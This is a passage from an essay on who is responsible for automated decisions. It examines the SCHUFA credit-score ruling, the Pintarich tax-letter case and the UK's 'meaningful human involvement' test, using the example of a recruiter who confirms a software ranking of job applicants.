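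*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, makes that harder. It concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that gives banks a score estimating how likely a person is to repay a loan. A lender turned down an applicant known as OQ, who then asked SCHUFA for information. SCHUFA disclosed the score and explained in general terms how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision and that SCHUFA had only helped prepare it.

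The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract with someone. According to Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, the judges noted that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases where the score is insufficient. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes their main reason, which was that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, people might get round Article 22 and there would be a gap in legal protection. OQ would then have no right to demand an explanation from SCHUFA, which knew how it had calculated the score, and the bank usually wouldn't know how the score was calculated.

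The ruling depends on how lenders behave. Verfassungsblog (2023) observes that it wasn't obvious a score could be a decision, and that the court relied on the German court's description of how strongly lenders draw on scores. A bank that regularly lends to people with poor scores, after looking at their circumstances, might be using the same score only as information. The judges didn't say how often a bank has to follow the scores to count as drawing strongly on them.

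If the recruiter confirms the first name almost every time, a rejected applicant might argue that the supplier's ranking was the real decision about him. If that argument were accepted, he could direct his questions to the supplier, which knows the weights. But the recruiter or her employer still chose to follow the ranking, just as each bank chose to follow the scores. The court treated the score as a decision so that somebody with the information would have to answer OQ, and a lender that refuses people without looking at their cases can still be to blame.

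In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that, among other changes, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would let companies leave more decisions to software, but it wouldn't define how much a person has to do before a decision stops being solely automated.

### The letter nobody read

Mr Pintarich, an Australian taxpayer who hadn't filed his returns on time, owed the tax office $1,156,787.72 in November 2014, including about $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest. An official, Mr Celantano, discussed the debt with both men, then typed some details into a computer template. The system produced and sent a letter that he didn't read. In it, the tax office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, "inclusive of" interest, by 30 January 2015.

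Mr Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed money and paid on the last day. The tax office later said that it had issued the letter in error and had never decided whether to cancel the rest, which came to more than $317,000. Mr Celantano testified that he hadn't meant the letter to mention interest. He had wrongly thought that he wasn't authorised to cancel so much.

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges agreed that Mr Pintarich's reading of the letter was the natural one. He lost because two of them, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, held that a decision to cancel interest needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but nobody had reached the conclusion, so there was no decision. They accepted that this might seem unfair, but thought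 such cases would be rare and that an agency would usually need evidence that a letter didn't reflect a real conclusion. The Tax Institute (2018), an Australian professional body, reports that the country's highest court refused to hear a further appeal because it had too little chance of success.

Justice Kerr dissented. He thought that the expectation of a human mental process "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since government departments already used automated systems to decide cases in bulk. He proposed looking at whether the official was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether people outside the agency would take the result for a decision. On that view, Mr Celantano was like someone who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake and signs it without checking. A court order that doesn't match what the judge intended is still an order until somebody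 corrects it. He also worried that an official could otherwise disown an unwelcome decision just by saying that he had been thinking something else.

The majority's test would have strange results in hiring. When the recruiter confirms the first name, she reaches no conclusion about the eleventh applicant, whose file she hasn't opened. It would be absurd to tell him that, since nobody thought about him, he hasn't been rejected. The judges considered a similar case. Two organisations had each asked a council for permission to hold a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day. The council refused one application by granting the other, whether or not anyone had considered the refusal separately. The majority accepted that a decision could be implicit for some legal purposes, but thought Mr Pintarich's case was different.

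Both sides seem to be partly right. The majority was right that nobody had judged whether Mr Pintarich's interest should be cancelled, so the letter's generous terms didn't reflect any official's view of his case. Justice Kerr was right that an office should normally stand by such a letter when it was sent by an official whose job was to send it. These claims conflict only if an office is bound only by its officials' actual judgments. A shop that misprices a coat may decide to honour the price without pretending that anyone thought the coat was worth so little.

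It also matters who benefits from a finding that nobody decided. The tax office could keep its claim to the money by pointing to its official's lack of thought. If an insurer's patients could use the same argument to cancel denials that no doctor had considered, requiring a mental process would protect them instead. Perhaps the people affected by an organisation's failure to think should be able to rely on that failure, but not the organisation itself.

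### Meaningful human involvement

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the European Union, and Parliament amended it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person, for example by ranking job applicants on how well they are likely to work.

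The Act leaves most of the definition of "meaningful" to regulators, courts and later regulations. European data protection authorities had already advised, in guidance on the EU's Article 22, that a token gesture isn't enough. The person should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A working reject button gives the recruiter the authority. Her competence depends on her training and on what the company tells her about the software. But if she opens only the first file, she hasn't considered all the relevant data.

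The permissive thesis that the power to reject an output is enough for responsibility would be a poor guide to data protection law's test of meaningful involvement. A person could have that power for years without once being meaningfully involved. The engineers' test is harder to pass because it requires someone to have been in charge of the work from the start, which data protection law does not. A recruiter who gets a finished ranking, reads the files and compares the applicants herself is surely involved in the choice.

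If her involvement in a significant decision isn't meaningful, the company must give the applicant information about the decision and let him give his side, obtain human intervention and contest the result. He can't claim these safeguards if her involvement is meaningful, so the company has an incentive to describe her as more involved than she is. It could later use that description to make her a scapegoat.

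The test can also give the right answer for reasons that have little to do with her conduct. Suppose she wants to read all the files but her manager allows her only four minutes. Her involvement may be too slight to count, and the applicant should get his safeguards, but she hasn't necessarily done anything wrong.

### What a signature tells other people

None of these practices requires the signer to have written the work or the standards behind it. Most require her to have considered the question her signature settles, and their demands differ so much because those questions differ. An engineer's seal settles whether a design is sound, so she needs to have controlled the decisions that make it sound. A director who ratifies a purchase settles only whether the company will be bound, so she needs to know the terms. A judge settles who is right on each of the main issues, and can use someone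 else's words to do it.

What the recruiter needs to understand before confirming a name would then depend on what others may reasonably take her confirmation to mean. If the company tells applicants that a recruiter chooses the best candidate, she should compare the candidates first. If it tells them that software ranks everyone and a recruiter checks whether the top-ranked person meets the requirements, she can honestly confirm that person after checking only the requirements. The second statement would be less flattering to the company, and many applicants would object to it, but their objections would concern the process the company actually uses.

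This can't be the whole standard, because a company could announce that its recruiters check nothing. Some decisions affect people so much that the person who signs should have done more, whatever the company announced. Engineering boards don't let a firm seal unsupervised plans just because the client agreed. A hospital couldn't make careless prescribing acceptable by posting a notice about it. In hiring, data protection law sets a modest minimum by requiring the company to give the applicant extra safeguards if the recruiter's part in the decision was only token.

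Ordinary contract law is an exception to this pattern. Someone who signs a contract without reading it is usually bound by its terms, though courts make exceptions for fraud and for some unfair clauses. Her signature doesn't show that she judged the terms to be fair. But the other party needs to be able to rely on it without finding out what she was thinking, and that is reason enough to hold her to the contract.

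### Legal reasons and moral ones

An employer may have to compensate someone injured by its driver's carelessness at work, even if it chose the driver well, trained him and maintained the van. The employer profits from the deliveries, can insure against accidents and can usually pay. These are good reasons to make it liable, but they don't show that it did anything blameworthy, and the driver was still careless. Similarly, if a court made a company compensate an applicant for a hidden fault in its software, the payment wouldn't by itself show that anyone there should feel guilty.

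Courts also have to settle disputes with the evidence they can get. Nobody can observe how hard a judge thought, so Canadian courts presume that he thought hard enough unless his reasons suggest otherwise. If every losing party could demand proof, few cases would end. Florida deals with the same difficulty by expecting an engineer to be able to show how she exercised control. Both approaches can lead to mistakes, such as clearing a lazy judge who writes well or faulting a careful engineer who keeps no records.

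Sometimes the law assigns duties to whoever can best perform them, which was part of the reasoning behind the SCHUFA ruling. Requiring SCHUFA to explain its score makes sense even if all its employees acted in good faith, just as it makes sense to ask a bystander with a phone to call an ambulance. To judge who morally wronged OQ, one would also have to ask whether the weights were fair, who chose them, and whether the lender had any reason to doubt them.

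Legal rules still affect moral responsibility in one way, by changing what people have undertaken to do. An engineer who knows what the public takes her seal to mean wrongs the people who rely on it if she seals plans she didn't supervise, even if the bridge stands for a century. If the recruiter's employer promises applicants that a person will consider their files, and she knows that she is that person, she has a duty to read them that she might not otherwise have had. If she didn't read them, the fourth applicant would have the same complaint against her even if she broke no law, for instance because the promise was in an advertisement that no court would enforce.
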